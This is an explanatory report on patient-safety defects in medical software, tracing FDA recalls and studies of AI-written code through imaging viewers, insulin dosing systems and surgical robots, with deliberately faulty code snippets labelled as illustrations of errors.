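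Ultrasound files keep their scale in separate fields, usually in centimetres. In July 2026 Merge began recalling version 9.5 of its PACS because the software could display measurements inaccurately, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge PACS and Merge OrthoPACS* (2026). The company told the 20 affected sites to compare the viewer's ultrasound measurements with those from the ultrasound machine. This is a good workaround because the machine's software calculates the length separately.

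An error that varies from case to case is harder to catch than one that is always large. The 3mensio Workstation, which doctors use to measure the heart and blood vessels, could overstate measurements by 0.8% to 34.4%, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-2767-2026* (2026). This happened only when certain versions of the software were used with Philips three-dimensional heart ultrasound files that contained colour blood-flow data. A 0.8% error has no clinical importance, so a doctor who had checked a few such cases might reasonably have trusted the next one.

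### Measuring density

CT also measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays. Doctors express this in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1000. The file doesn't store these values directly. A program has to calculate them:

HU = slope × stored value + intercept

The slope and intercept are in the header. Many scanners use a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1024, so a model will have seen code with −1024 written straight into it many times. Here are the short version and the correct one:

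```python
hu = pixels - 1024                                      # assumes the usual scanner

hu = pixels * ds.RescaleSlope + ds.RescaleIntercept     # reads the header
```

On most scanners, both lines give the same answer, but the scanner in this example has an intercept of −1,000. If the mass has a stored value of 1,040, its true density is 1 × 1,040 − 1,000 = 40 HU. The short version gives 1,040 − 1,024 = 16 HU.

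Those 24 units can change the patient's care. *Management of the Incidental Renal Mass on CT* (Herts, Silverman and colleagues, 2018) sets out advice for the American College of Radiology. On a scan without contrast dye, it classifies a uniform mass between −10 and 20 HU as a benign, fluid-filled cyst that needs no further tests. A uniform mass between 21 and 69 HU could be solid, and possibly a cancer, so it needs another scan. The woman would be called back at 40 HU, but at 16 HU her report would probably mention a harmless cyst, and nobody would look again.

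The radiologist probably wouldn't see the difference by eye. For the abdomen, viewers commonly spread about 400 HU across the full range from black to white, so a shift of 24 HU darkens the image by 6% of that range. A larger error would be safer because the first user would report it. For example, if a scanner stored its values with an intercept of 0, the short version would give the kidney almost the density of air.

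A test image with a known answer would catch the smaller error, because water would read −24 instead of 0. A radiologist who happened to measure something of known density might also catch it. If the woman had scans both before and after an injection of contrast dye, the doctor would look at the change between them, and the missing 24 units would cancel out. The error does the most harm on a single scan without dye, the kind on which doctors often find a kidney mass by accident.

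In PET scans, which show how strongly tissue takes up a radioactive tracer, each slice may have its own slope, so code that reads the slope once and applies it to the whole stack can misstate the uptake in other slices. The usual measure, the standardized uptake value (SUV), also depends on the time between the injection and the scan, because the tracer decays. Intelerad recalled an IntelePACS module that miscalculated the SUV only on days when the clocks change, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall IntelePACS Image fusion module* (2025).

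A one-hour error in the elapsed time would change the SUV substantially, because fluorine-18, the most common PET tracer, loses half its activity in about 110 minutes. A true SUV of 2.5 would come out as about 3.7 if the program added an hour, or 1.7 if it lost one. Doctors use the SUV to help judge whether a tumour is active and whether treatment is working. A tester who picked a date at random would have about a 1 in 180 chance of choosing an affected day. Intelerad asked its customers to review scans from clock-change days as far back as 2022, so the defective software may have been in use for about three years.

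### From measurement to treatment

If the woman's report is based on the viewer's mirrored image, the surgeon may plan to operate on the wrong kidney. Surgical teams check the side before they start, but often against the report or the images. This check stops a surgeon who departs from the plan, but it may miss a mistake in the plan itself.

Some imaging software provides the measurements used to make a device for a particular patient. When the main artery in the abdomen bulges near the kidneys, surgeons can line it with a stent graft, a fabric tube with holes that let blood through to the kidneys. Planning software records the position of each hole as a point on a clock face. In July 2025 a manufacturer recalled planning software because a user could move the 12 o'clock point on one clock face without the others moving to match, according to *psur report*. The holes could end up in the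 wrong places and disrupt blood flow.

In an artery 24 mm wide, one hour on the clock is a distance of about 6 mm along the wall, roughly the width of an artery that supplies a kidney. The software might have measured every distance correctly, but when one number changed, it did not recalculate the others that depended on it. A test that enters one position and checks that it appears on the screen would miss this defect.

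### What DICOM conformance means

Manufacturers often describe their products as DICOM conformant. This means they have published a conformance statement, a document in a standard format that lists which types of image the product can send, receive or store, and which forms of compression it can handle. Manufacturers write these statements themselves, and the organisation behind DICOM does not certify them. Hospital engineers use the statements to judge whether a new scanner and an existing PACS should be able to exchange files.

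Conformance therefore concerns data exchange and does not show that the software is clinically safe. A viewer could receive every CT file exactly as its conformance statement specifies and still subtract 1024 from every pixel or mirror every image.

The statement can still help someone decide whether a viewer is fit for use. If it doesn't list Enhanced Multi-frame files, the viewer should refuse to open them, and a tester can check this by trying one. If it does list them, the tester still has to check that the viewer displays the image in the correct orientation. A viewer that a clinician built by prompting an AI may have no statement, and the only evidence that it works may be that it opened the clinician's sample files.

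### Experiments with AI-written imaging code

There is little direct research on how well language models handle these rules. The most relevant experiments are in *Towards Fully Automated Medical Imaging Code Generation via Validation-Based Context Engineering* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes AutoMedImg, a system in which several AI agents plan, write and test a program that trains a model to analyse medical images. The tasks came from six public datasets. In five, the model had to outline structures such as abdominal organs, parts of the heart or the prostate. In the sixth, it had to name the organ in a small CT image.

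The researchers scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap with an expert's outline to 1 for a perfect match. They also counted how often a person had to step in to correct an error or give guidance. Commercial coding tools needed 5 to 17 interventions per task. Their code was usually valid, but they often chose unsuitable preprocessing or ignored that a scan is three-dimensional.

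The clearest failure came from GPT-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Much like the tablet viewer above, it resized scans as if they were ordinary photographs instead of resampling them according to their spacing in millimetres. This lost the scans' physical scale, and the model's Dice score on one set of abdominal scans was 0.0067. The model did not detect or correct the mistake by itself.

AutoMedImg needed no interventions on any task. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the underlying model, it scored between 0.77 and 0.95 on the outlining tasks and identified 99% of the organs correctly. Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed:

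| Part removed | Extra human interventions | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests on each module | +3.50 | −4.5% |
| Separate agents (one agent did everything) | +1.33 | −10.2% |
| Review of the planned design | +0.57 | −4.7% |
| Written knowledge of medical imaging | +0.33 | −13.7% |
| Check of the dataset's properties | +0.10 | −3.3% |

Without the tests, people had to step in much more often, because mistakes such as mismatched data shapes stop a program from running. Without the written knowledge of medical imaging, people had to step in only slightly more often, but the results became much worse. The agents' code still ran, but some of it used general image tools that break the spacing information. Tests alone may therefore leave the most dangerous imaging mistakes in place. The system's written rules covered voxel spacing, orientation and the normal range of CT values, and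 a developer could give any coding agent a similar list.

Removing the final test of the assembled program added 2.50 interventions, even though each module had already passed its own tests. Such modules can still fail when combined. In the paper's example, one module supplies an image under the label "image" while the next expects "data".

These results are weak evidence that the code would be safe in a hospital. The public datasets mostly come in research formats, so somebody else had already converted them from DICOM. If a program mirrors both the scan and the expert's outline, the two overlap just as well, so the Dice score cannot detect the error. One of the system's own tests checks that CT values fall within the expected range, but a kidney mass would pass at either 16 or 40 HU. AutoMedImg also uses formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof, but only for properties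 that a program swapping left and right would still satisfy, such as whether training eventually finishes after the model has loaded.

Zhao and colleagues ran each configuration three times and reported the best result, but a hospital would also need to know the worst. The underlying models are about a year old, and current ones would probably need less help. The researchers put the cost of a complete program at $20 to $40, compared with $200 to $600 for a developer, and the average time at 32 minutes. People will therefore have good reason to use such systems even if the safety questions are unsettled.

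### A viewer built by prompting

The team behind VibeRad, a radiology viewer from the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB), worked with much less checking. James Weatherhead, a student training as both a doctor and a researcher, was looking for an idea for a Google DeepMind competition when the university's chief AI officer wondered whether Gemini 3 could build a DICOM viewer. According to UTMB, a rough viewer began to take shape after three or four messages. Over the next few weeks, Weatherhead's team, including a professional software engineer, turned it into a teaching tool. Students can browse MRI scans, mark and measure them, and ask an AI tutor to explain what they see, at levels from high school to residency. VibeRad was one of 50 winners among 4,096 entries.

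The judges assessed it as a competition entry, and Weatherhead found that the tutor could teach him. UTMB's account mentions no test of whether the viewer shows left and right correctly, puts slices in order or measures accurately, and no comparison with a clinical viewer. Weatherhead calls it "a teaching prototype, not a clinical tool", so the lack of such tests is understandable. MRI has no equivalent of the Hounsfield scale, so the intercept error would matter less here. But the measuring tool still depends on pixel spacing, and a mirrored brain would teach students to look on the wrong side.

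The university would need to test all of this before anyone used the viewer on a patient. That step could be easy to skip, because a resident who has learned on VibeRad already knows how to open a scan in it, and the picture would not show whether the measurements are right.

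## Tracing a defect through connected devices

A defect in imaging software usually affects a patient only after a doctor has looked at the image and decided what to do. In connected devices, the next program may act on a wrong number within minutes, before anyone has seen it.

In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and software adjusts an insulin pump to match. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too much can leave someone unconscious, and too little for too long can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill.

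| Stage | What it does | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Measures glucose | Gives a low reading when glucose is normal |
| Firmware | Turns the sensor's signal into a number, or runs the pump's motor | Delivers the wrong amount |
| Radio link | Carries readings and commands between sensor, pump and phone | Loses or repeats a message |
| Phone app | Displays readings and accepts doses | Misreads what the user types |
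| Cloud service | Stores data and passes it to family or clinic | Shifts readings to the wrong time |
| Hospital record | Holds the data that clinicians use to change settings | Files readings under the wrong patient |

In some systems the pump's firmware calculates the automatic doses, and in others the phone app does. A defect in any other stage can still stop or change treatment. Two recalls illustrate this, though neither has any known link to AI-written code.

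### The app that drained a pump's battery

Tandem Diabetes Care's t:slim X2 pump calculates automatic doses itself and can work without a phone. Its companion app, t:connect, provides a "secondary display" of readings and alarms, according to Tandem Diabetes Care (2024). The app also uploads data and, on some phones, lets the user request or cancel a bolus, a dose given all at once.

Tandem released version 2.7 of its t:connect iPhone app on 12 February 2024. The app could crash repeatedly, and the phone's operating system restarted it each time, as it normally does with a crashed app. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, this cycle caused so much Bluetooth traffic that the insulin pump's battery could run down early. When the battery ran out, the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin, although no software in this chain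 had miscalculated a dose.

The recall covered 85,863 devices in the US, and the FDA put it in Class I, its most serious category. Tandem knew of one injury when the recall became public on 26 March, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall*. By 15 April the FDA had reports of 224 injuries, about one for every 380 devices, and no deaths. Until they received the letter, many users may have blamed themselves for forgetting to charge the pump.

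In August, Tandem reported a lower total of 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalizations. Tandem counted only confirmed high blood sugar and events that needed medical intervention, so the two totals probably measure different things.

Neither the FDA nor Tandem explains in its notice how the company found the fault. Tandem began the recall five weeks after the release and told users to install version 2.7.1. Some pumps still ran down early, so in August it advised users to charge the pump for 10 to 15 minutes every day. Tandem released version 2.8.2 on 20 August, more than six months after the faulty version.

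A test of the complete system would probably have caught this before release. Testers could have left phones paired with pumps for several days and compared battery use with a limit in the specification. The same test on version 2.7.1 could have shown that the first repair was incomplete. Tests of the app alone might have shown the crash, but a crash in a secondary display looks minor. A coding agent with only the app's code and tests would face the same problem, because the harm occurred in another device.

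### The missing decimal point

Insulet's Omnipod 5 is a wearable insulin pump that people can control from an Android phone. If a user changed a dose to less than one unit and typed the decimal point first, the app could drop the point, turning .2 units into 2 or .20 into 20, according to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*.

A few lines of code can produce this behaviour. These are an illustration and not Insulet's code:

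```python
def add_key(text, key):
    if key == "." and text == "":
        return text          # ignores a point with nothing before it
    return text + key
```

When the user types a point, a 2 and a 0, the function ignores the point and then accepts both digits, although the second line looks like sensible input checking.

Young children are the most likely to need such small doses, and the system is for anyone aged two or over. If one unit lowers a child's glucose by 150 mg/dL, 0.2 units would lower it by 30 mg/dL and 2 units by 300 mg/dL, far more than the child could safely lose.

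The user would also have to miss the wrong number on the screen before starting the dose. In its *Medical Device Correction* (2023), Insulet told customers that the app was safe to keep using because it always delivers the amount they confirm. The FDA still classified the recall as Class I. Insulet received two reports of injuries and none of deaths, so the confirmation screens may have stopped many errors. But someone who has just typed .2 expects to see .2, and people often overlook a missing decimal point.

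The FDA's notice lists 28,919 devices in the US. Its recall database entry, *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 App* (2024), lists 27,000 users across the US, Germany and the UK. The smaller number looks like a rounded, earlier estimate. The notice lists 7 November 2023 as the date Insulet started the recall, while the database lists 30 November, the day Insulet wrote to customers.

Users found and reported this fault. By the dates in the FDA's notice, Insulet started the recall about six and a half months after it began distributing the affected versions. It released a corrected version on 7 December and blocked the old ones after 20 December. The controllers it supplied to US customers were unaffected because they ran version 1.0.91. Controllers supplied in the UK ran version 1.2.0 and had the fault, according to Insulet's *Field Safety Notification* (2023). A change between those versions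 may therefore have introduced the fault.

Testing the dose field by itself would have revealed this defect. There are only 16,104 ways to press up to four keys on a keypad with ten digits and a point, and a computer can try them all in moments. For each entry, the field should either show the number typed or reject it. A list of hazards should have prompted this test, because hospitals have long taught staff to write 0.2 instead of .2. A tester who always typed the zero would have missed the defect, whoever wrote the code.

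### Faults in data exchange

Each of these recalls involved one company's products. When programs from different makers exchange readings, each may work correctly by its own rules and still misinterpret the other's data.

Units are a common source of trouble. American devices give glucose in mg/dL, while British ones use mmol/L, and a reading in mg/dL is about 18 times larger. A program that confuses the two for a glucose reading will usually show an impossible value. Settings are more dangerous. A dosing program divides the excess glucose by a sensitivity factor, which is how far one unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose:

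correction dose = (glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity factor

With a glucose of 180 mg/dL, a target of 100 mg/dL and a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, the insulin dose is 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6 units. In mmol/L, the same factor is 2.8. If the program treats 2.8 as mg/dL, it calculates 80 ÷ 2.8, or about 29 units. A check that the factor lies within a normal range would stop this error, but not every error of this kind. For example, a child's factor of 216 mg/dL is 12 in mmol/L, and 12 mg/dL is a believable factor for an adult who needs a lot of insulin.

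Accurate time matters because insulin keeps working for hours. Before recommending a dose, a program uses the times of earlier doses to estimate how much insulin is still active, then subtracts that amount. If someone sets the phone's clock forward six hours, the program may treat a recent dose as used up and recommend too much. People do change their clocks, for example to trick a game, and Loop and Learn (2025), a support group for users of open-source insulin software, tells them to lock the setting. Time zones can also mislead a clinician. If a patient in Boston has low glucose at 3 a.m. in winter and the record uses universal time, it will show the low at 8 a.m., and the clinician may reduce the wrong dose.

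The Diabettech blog post *A world of pure imagination* describes a time error in analysis code written with AI. The program treated times in microseconds as if they were nanoseconds, which made every interval 1,000 times too short and squeezed 30 days of data into 43 minutes. Every record overlapped every other, so a check showed all 1,928 insulin doses as matched, when the true figure was 62%. The blogger caught the error because a perfect score was implausible for such data. This code analysed old records and did not control a pump.

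A device that can't take a measurement often sends a special code instead. In one standard Bluetooth format for medical readings, the code for "not a number" becomes 2,047 if a program decodes it as an ordinary value. With the settings above, a dosing program that read this as a glucose of 2,047 mg/dL would calculate a dose of about 39 units of insulin. Some other systems send 0 when a reading is missing, which a dosing program could mistake for dangerously low glucose and stop the insulin. The specification for the receiving program should list these codes, as a later section describes for pulse-oximeter data.

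Missing values can also hide broken software. Diabettech's *Beyond Carb Counting* describes Boost, an experimental version of an open-source dosing app. One of its components returned an empty value both when it had nothing to recommend and when its model failed to load, so the two cases looked the same. The fault affected no doses because the developer first runs each new component as a "shadow", which logs what it would have done but delivers nothing. Claude Code helped build Boost's models, but the article does not link it to this fault.

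Devices can also file readings under the wrong patient, the same error that occurs in image archives. Each sensor sends a serial number, and another program has to link that number to a person. If a ward moves a monitor to another bed and nobody updates the assignment, one patient's normal readings may hide another's deterioration. The software could reduce this risk by recording which patient used each device and when, and by holding back readings that fall outside those times.

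### Patients' own insulin software

Some people with diabetes run dosing software that no manufacturer sells. Users of apps such as Loop, AndroidAPS and Trio build the program from public code, install it on their phones, and let it read their sensors and control their pumps. Trio's developers state that it is for use "at your own risk" and has no FDA approval.

The published results are good. *A Guide to Open-Source AID Outcomes* (Alvarez, 2025) summarizes studies that found less low blood glucose and no increase in serious adverse events. It also reports that time in the target glucose range was about 10 to 15% higher than with commercial systems. That probably overstates the advantage, because CREATE, the randomized trial it cites, compared open-source dosing with pumps that did not adjust insulin automatically. Many users are also unusually skilled and motivated. Still, according to Loop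 and Learn, the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards call the Loop and OpenAPS algorithms "safe and effective".

Those results mostly predate AI-written code. Taylor Patterson, a Loop user, has added a set of features called PowerPack, and every new program file names Claude Code as a coauthor (taylorpatterson-T1D, 2026, *Loop (AID) PowerPack*). All the features are off by default and Loop's dosing algorithm is unchanged, but some of them change the algorithm's inputs. One adds a second carbohydrate entry for fatty or high-protein meals, and Loop then doses for it.

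Another feature, AutoPresets, detects walking and switches Loop to a preset the user has chosen, which may reduce insulin for exercise. The change history in taylorpatterson-T1D's *GraphDetailView* (2026) shows that the feature, which Claude coauthored, at one point counted nine steps in two minutes as a walk. Someone moving around a kitchen could have received less insulin than they needed. Patterson raised the threshold to 40 steps in two minutes, but iPhones delay timers when an app is in the background, so a two-minute check sometimes ran after almost five minutes. Forty steps in that time still counted as a walk, so he changed the rule to use the actual time elapsed.

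This is a real defect in AI-written code that could affect a patient's insulin, although the project pages contain no reports of harm. As with t:connect, the first repair was incomplete and the phone's operating system contributed to the problem. A test with the app open on a desk would have missed the delay.

LoopKit's *Contributing to Loop* now allows AI for small, well-understood tasks, requires contributors to understand all the code they submit, and rules out contributions that are "largely AI-generated". In May 2026 Patterson withdrew a proposal with 264 commits, citing the new rules, and continued in his own copy of the project. The policy protects the main version of Loop, but anyone can still install PowerPack, now without review by Loop's maintainers.

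### AI advice inside the app

PowerPack can also send data to a language model while the app is in use. Its FoodFinder feature estimates carbohydrates from a photograph and fills in the meal entry, which the user must confirm. LoopInsights suggests changes to dosing settings. Users pay for their own access to a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

Diabettech's *Bolt AI into your loop* (August 2026) reports tests of both kinds of advice. When the blogger submitted one photograph of paella 500 times, the carbohydrate estimates ranged from 55 to 484 grams. For someone who takes one unit of insulin per 10 grams, those estimates correspond to doses of about 5 to 48 units. Repeating a question does not always expose an error. For example, three models consistently estimated 28 grams for a cheese sandwich whose wrapper listed 40.

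Diabettech considers advice on settings more dangerous than meal estimates, because a wrong estimate affects one dose while the person is awake, but a wrong sensitivity factor affects every automatic correction, including those made while the person sleeps. The blogger ran a commercial app's workflow 490 times on his own data with 11 models. His sensitivity factor was 56 mg/dL, but one model proposed 14 different values between 30 and 180. For glucose 80 mg/dL above target, his setting gives a correction of 1.4 units, while the proposed values give between 0.4 and 2.7 units. An ordinary user would have seen only one of these answers. The tests cover one person's record, but they show that the same data can produce very different advice. The developer withdrew the app after the results were published.

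LoopInsights has more safeguards. Patterson's project page, *LoopInsights AI-powered therapy settings analysis* (2026), describes a 20% limit on any change and a requirement that users confirm each one, except in a hidden developer mode. According to the change history, the code rejects suggestions at 25%, so the project page may not match the code. Either limit would catch the change in the child's sensitivity factor from 216 to 12, which a range check misses, because the change is far larger than 25%.

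Patterson also revised the instructions to the model after reading an earlier Diabettech study, which found that models ignored patients' data in favour of textbook values. Public criticism led to a public change, which is an advantage of open code. But the new instructions describe the system as "Loop (oref-based)". Oref is the algorithm behind OpenAPS, AndroidAPS and Trio, and Loop uses a different one. The app would still run normally, but the model would give advice based on wrong assumptions about how Loop doses. The mistake is visible only because the project is public, and someone still had to know enough to spot it.

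### Who answers for a change

According to the blog Diabettech, open-source projects avoid medical-device rules in Europe because they publish code and do not supply a finished device. Each user builds the app for personal use. The blogger thinks this protection also covers a feature that connects to the user's own AI account, but ends if the developer runs an AI service for others or distributes finished apps. This is one person's reading of the law, and the article cites no court ruling for or against it.

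When users connect their own AI accounts, the developer's code can check and limit the model's answers, but the developer normally never sees them. A central service would let the developer watch for bad advice and switch back to an older model. However, a faulty update would then reach everyone at once, and the developer would become a manufacturer with legal duties. Diabettech finds no solution to this trade-off, but recommends that the model should never be able to change the maximum dose. The research system GlucOS, covered later, further develops this separation between the model and the dose limit.

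Tidepool, a diabetes software organization, has shown that an open-source dosing algorithm can get FDA clearance, which gives it a maker responsible for changes. Nobody has that duty for patients' own versions. Insulet could write to every affected Omnipod customer and block the faulty app until they updated it. If PowerPack had an equally dangerous defect, Patterson could publish a correction, but he could not make anyone install it, and he might not know who was using the old version.

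## Tracing a defect through robots

A connected insulin pump may act on a wrong number within minutes, but a robot can do so within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to step in. In most robotic surgery, the surgeon watches the instruments and can correct small errors, but only while the video is clear and the arms respond to the controls.

None of the recalls below has a known link to AI-written code. The tests of AI-written robot code used factory arms, drones and benchmark programs, so they are indirect evidence about medical robots.

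### When code moves something

A surgical robot's control program reads the position of the surgeon's hands, works out where the instrument should go and sends the motors a new command, hundreds of times a second or more. Suppose the arm is moving at 50 mm per second when the surgeon stops, and the program stalls for 20 milliseconds at that moment. If the motors keep following the last command, the arm travels further than it should:

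50 mm/s × 0.020 s = 1 mm

In an artery 3 mm wide, that is a third of the way across.

An ordinary request could cause the stall. If a developer asks a coding agent to record the arm's movements, the agent may write each position to disk from inside the control loop. This usually takes a few microseconds, but occasionally the program has to wait for the disk. The program still calculates every position correctly, so a test that checks only the positions will pass. To find the fault, a tester has to run the program for hours on the real hardware and look at the longest delay, because the average will look fine.

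Robots also have more coordinate systems to reconcile than image viewers do, because the base, the camera and the instrument each have their own axes. Suppose the camera is turned 30° relative to the base, and the surgeon moves a hand to shift the instrument 10 mm to the right on the screen. The program should move the instrument 8.7 mm along one of the base's axes and 5 mm along another. If it skips the conversion and moves 10 mm along the first axis, the tip ends up 5.2 mm from the right place. When the camera is aligned with the base, the movement is correct even without the conversion, so a tester who never turned the camera would miss the defect. A surgeon who saw the instrument drift would probably compensate, but nobody can see the tip when a robot guides a drill into bone from a CT scan.

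The same error can be harmless or serious depending on what the instrument is touching. A program that controls position keeps pushing the instrument until it reaches its target. If soft tissue resists with 0.5 newtons per millimetre, a 1 mm overshoot adds about 0.5 newtons, roughly the weight of an egg. Bone barely deforms, so the arm bends instead. If the arm bends 1 mm for every 20 newtons, the same overshoot adds about 20 newtons, the weight of a 2 kg bag.

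Finally, nobody can undo a robot's movement the way a hospital restores a database from a backup. Reversing an instrument along its path can tear any tissue it is holding. Even stopping can be dangerous, since a powered leg brace that freezes in mid-step could make the patient fall. The specification therefore needs to define a safe response for each stage of a task. If a developer only asks for the robot to "stop on error", the model has to generate the other responses without guidance.

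### The check that did not report failures

The da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical, has long been the leading surgical robot. Each system has four arms that hold the camera and instruments. Inside each arm, a threaded shaft called a ball screw turns a motor's rotation into straight movement, driving the instrument in and out. If the screw is bent, it may eventually break.

Intuitive began a field action over ball screw failures in 2022 and introduced a test to find bent screws early. Because of a software error, the test did not show service technicians whether an arm had passed or failed, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026), and arms that had failed stayed in clinical use. On 7 and 13 November 2025, Intuitive emailed "Urgent Stop Use" letters to customers with affected systems and said it would schedule site visits to correct them.

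The quantity of 219 in the FDA's record is the number of arms, not systems. The serial numbers listed belong to arms on 124 systems, and for 18 of those systems all four arms are listed.

The defect was in the safety check, and the code that moves the arms may have worked correctly. Someone who looked for hazards only in the motion code would have missed it. The failure was also hard to notice, because a technician who sees no warning will assume that the screw is sound. Hospitals use inspections to catch worn parts before they fail, and the software error weakened that protection wherever technicians relied on the test.

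Intuitive could have exposed the error with a simple test, by running the check on an arm with a screw it knew to be bent and seeing whether the technician got a failure message. Anyone who asks a coding agent to write a safety check should do the same, because a check that never reports a failure gives the same result on healthy equipment as a working one. The FDA lists the recall's cause as "Process control", so a researcher who counted software recalls by that field alone would miss this one.

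In a mechanical recall of the same robots, Intuitive warned in April 2026 that screws on a part of some arms could break over time, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci X and Da Vinci Xi* (2026). That recall covers 2,781 units, far more than the software recall, but staff can inspect the joint before each operation and try to move it by hand. All six screws have to break before the part comes off. Hospital staff had no comparable way to notice the missing test result.

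Two smaller recalls concern the da Vinci 5 model. In December 2025 Intuitive began correcting 47 consoles whose viewer displays had shipped with outdated firmware, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026). The surgeon could lose one display, and with it depth perception, or lose both and see nothing. The instruments would remain active because the system would not register a fault. Intuitive told surgeons that they could stop the movement by lifting their head out of the viewer or pressing the emergency stop. A bedside colleague should then use an external monitor to move the instruments to a safe place before anyone restarted the system. Newer firmware evidently existed, so reviewing the latest code would not have prevented this, and the manufacturer also had to check which version each unit contained.

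The other recall covers 12 consoles running software version P1.2.1. After that version was released, an error could remove the user interface from an external monitor, according to RegDataLab's *Z-1428-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2026). The bedside colleague would need an external monitor if the surgeon's displays failed. It is unclear whether the camera picture could disappear too, but the two recalls show why engineers should consider faults in combination, since a backup may have its own defect.

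### How a robot's programs exchange messages

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free collection of tools and libraries. A robot built with ROS runs many small programs, called nodes. One might read the camera, another plan a path and a third drive the motors. A node publishes messages on a named topic, such as "camera" or "stop", and any other node can subscribe to that topic. Developers can therefore build a robot's software from nodes that different teams wrote.

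The connections between a robot's parts are a common source of defects. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 121 of these bugs from ten open-source projects. Communication inside the robot's software accounted for 83 of them, the robot's surroundings for 20 and its hardware for 18. The study covers robot software in general and was not designed to assess AI-written code.

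In one case, a user's request to cancel a task crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving after it hit an obstacle. Another program calculated a vehicle's turning speed in the wrong direction. In eight cases, two nodes used different names for the same connection. If, for example, the stop button publishes on "stop" and the arm listens on "emergency_stop", both programs run normally but the arm never gets the message.

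Delivery settings can cause the same failure even when the names match. In ROS 2, the newer version of the framework, a sender offers a level of delivery and a receiver demands one. With "best effort", ROS 2 sends each message without resending any that get lost, which suits a stream of camera images. With "reliable", it resends lost messages. If the sender offers only best effort and the receiver demands reliable, ROS 2 does not connect them. Here is how that might happen with a stop button:

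```python
# In the stop button's program
stop_pub = node.create_publisher(Bool, "stop", qos_profile_sensor_data)

# In the arm's program
stop_sub = node.create_subscription(Bool, "stop", halt_arm, 10)
```

The first program uses a ready-made profile for sensor data, which sets delivery to best effort. The second sets only the message queue length, to 10, so ROS 2 applies its default, reliable delivery. Both lines are valid and both programs start, but when a nurse presses the button, no message arrives and the arm keeps moving.

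ROS 2 normally logs a warning about the mismatch, but someone has to read it. A coding agent could easily write both lines, especially if it worked on the two programs in separate sessions. Testing each program alone would probably miss the fault, because the tester would send the arm a stop message with matching settings. Starting both programs and pressing the button would expose the fault in seconds. An interlock, covered in a later section, could stop the arm without this message.

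### How well models write robot code

*ROSTrans* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement, using a benchmark of 108 tasks in which a model must convert code from ROS 1 to ROS 2. The two versions handle communication so differently that renaming functions is not enough. Manufacturers with old robot software have good reason to use AI for this conversion.

The researchers took code from more than 70 open-source projects and removed key parts, typically about 13 lines. A comment in each gap described what the missing code had to do. Each of six models tried every task five times, returning the completed ROS 2 files in a single answer each time. A program then placed those files in a working ROS 2 package, built it, started the nodes and tested how they behaved. The models could not change the tests.

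Interface tasks cover basic communication, such as sending a message or answering a request. Behaviour tasks combine several functions, such as sensing and control, in one program. System tasks involve several nodes or files that must work together. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed.

| Model | Interface (44 tasks) | Behaviour (29 tasks) | System (35 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
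| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2 | 11.7 | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.5 | 12.4 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.5 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6.4 | 3.4 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 4.5 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.6 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 5.7 |
| All six models | 6.4 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 7.8 |

The models did best at the system level, although it sounds like the hardest. The researchers warn against treating the levels as a scale of difficulty, partly because the tests for some system tasks check fewer things.

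More than half of all attempts (56.5%) built but failed when the program ran. Some of these programs crashed because of a missing component, which a developer would notice at once. But in 32% of all attempts, the program ran and did something other than what the tests expected. In one task, the program had to fetch a list of albums from a music server and then request the titles on each one. The model used valid ROS 2 functions but made only one request. A service tool with that mistake might check one of a robot's arms and skip the other three.

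Models also did badly on coordinate systems. Only 2.9% of attempts passed when a task's tests checked transforms, which ROS uses to convert positions between sets of axes. There were only about eight such tasks, so the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the concern that a model may skip such a conversion.

The overall scores are lower than a current coding agent could achieve. The models could not edit the list of components that each package declares, so some programs failed because they lacked an entry that an engineer would have added. The models also had to get the code right without running it. When Zhao and colleagues let two of them see the results of a run and try again up to three times, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 12 solved tasks to 53, and GPT-5.5 from 12 to 51. About half of the tasks still remained unsolved after these repairs, though newer models would probably do better.

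None of the tasks involved moving a physical robot or measuring how well it moved, so a program could pass every test and still stall for 20 milliseconds or make a robot press too hard.

### What simulation catches and misses

Developers often try robot code in a simulator first, because a simulated arm can't hurt anyone. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes programs for ABB's industrial arms, runs them in ABB's simulator and corrects them. The simulator revealed errors that checking the code alone could not. Some programs released a suction gripper at the wrong height or sent the arm to places it could not reach. In others, the motions for recovering after something went wrong depended on the arm's configuration. The system still needed an expert to set it up and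 supervise the result.

The recovery errors are especially relevant to medicine because a robot may have to withdraw from a patient after a fault. A developer who tests recovery from only one convenient position learns little about whether it works from other positions.

Simulators leave things out, though. Many pause their clock while the control program computes, so a 20-millisecond stall has no effect on the simulated arm. A simulator that treats objects as rigid can't show how tissue stretches or tears. And if the same developer or model writes both the robot's code and the simulated scene, both may contain the same wrong assumption about the camera's axes.

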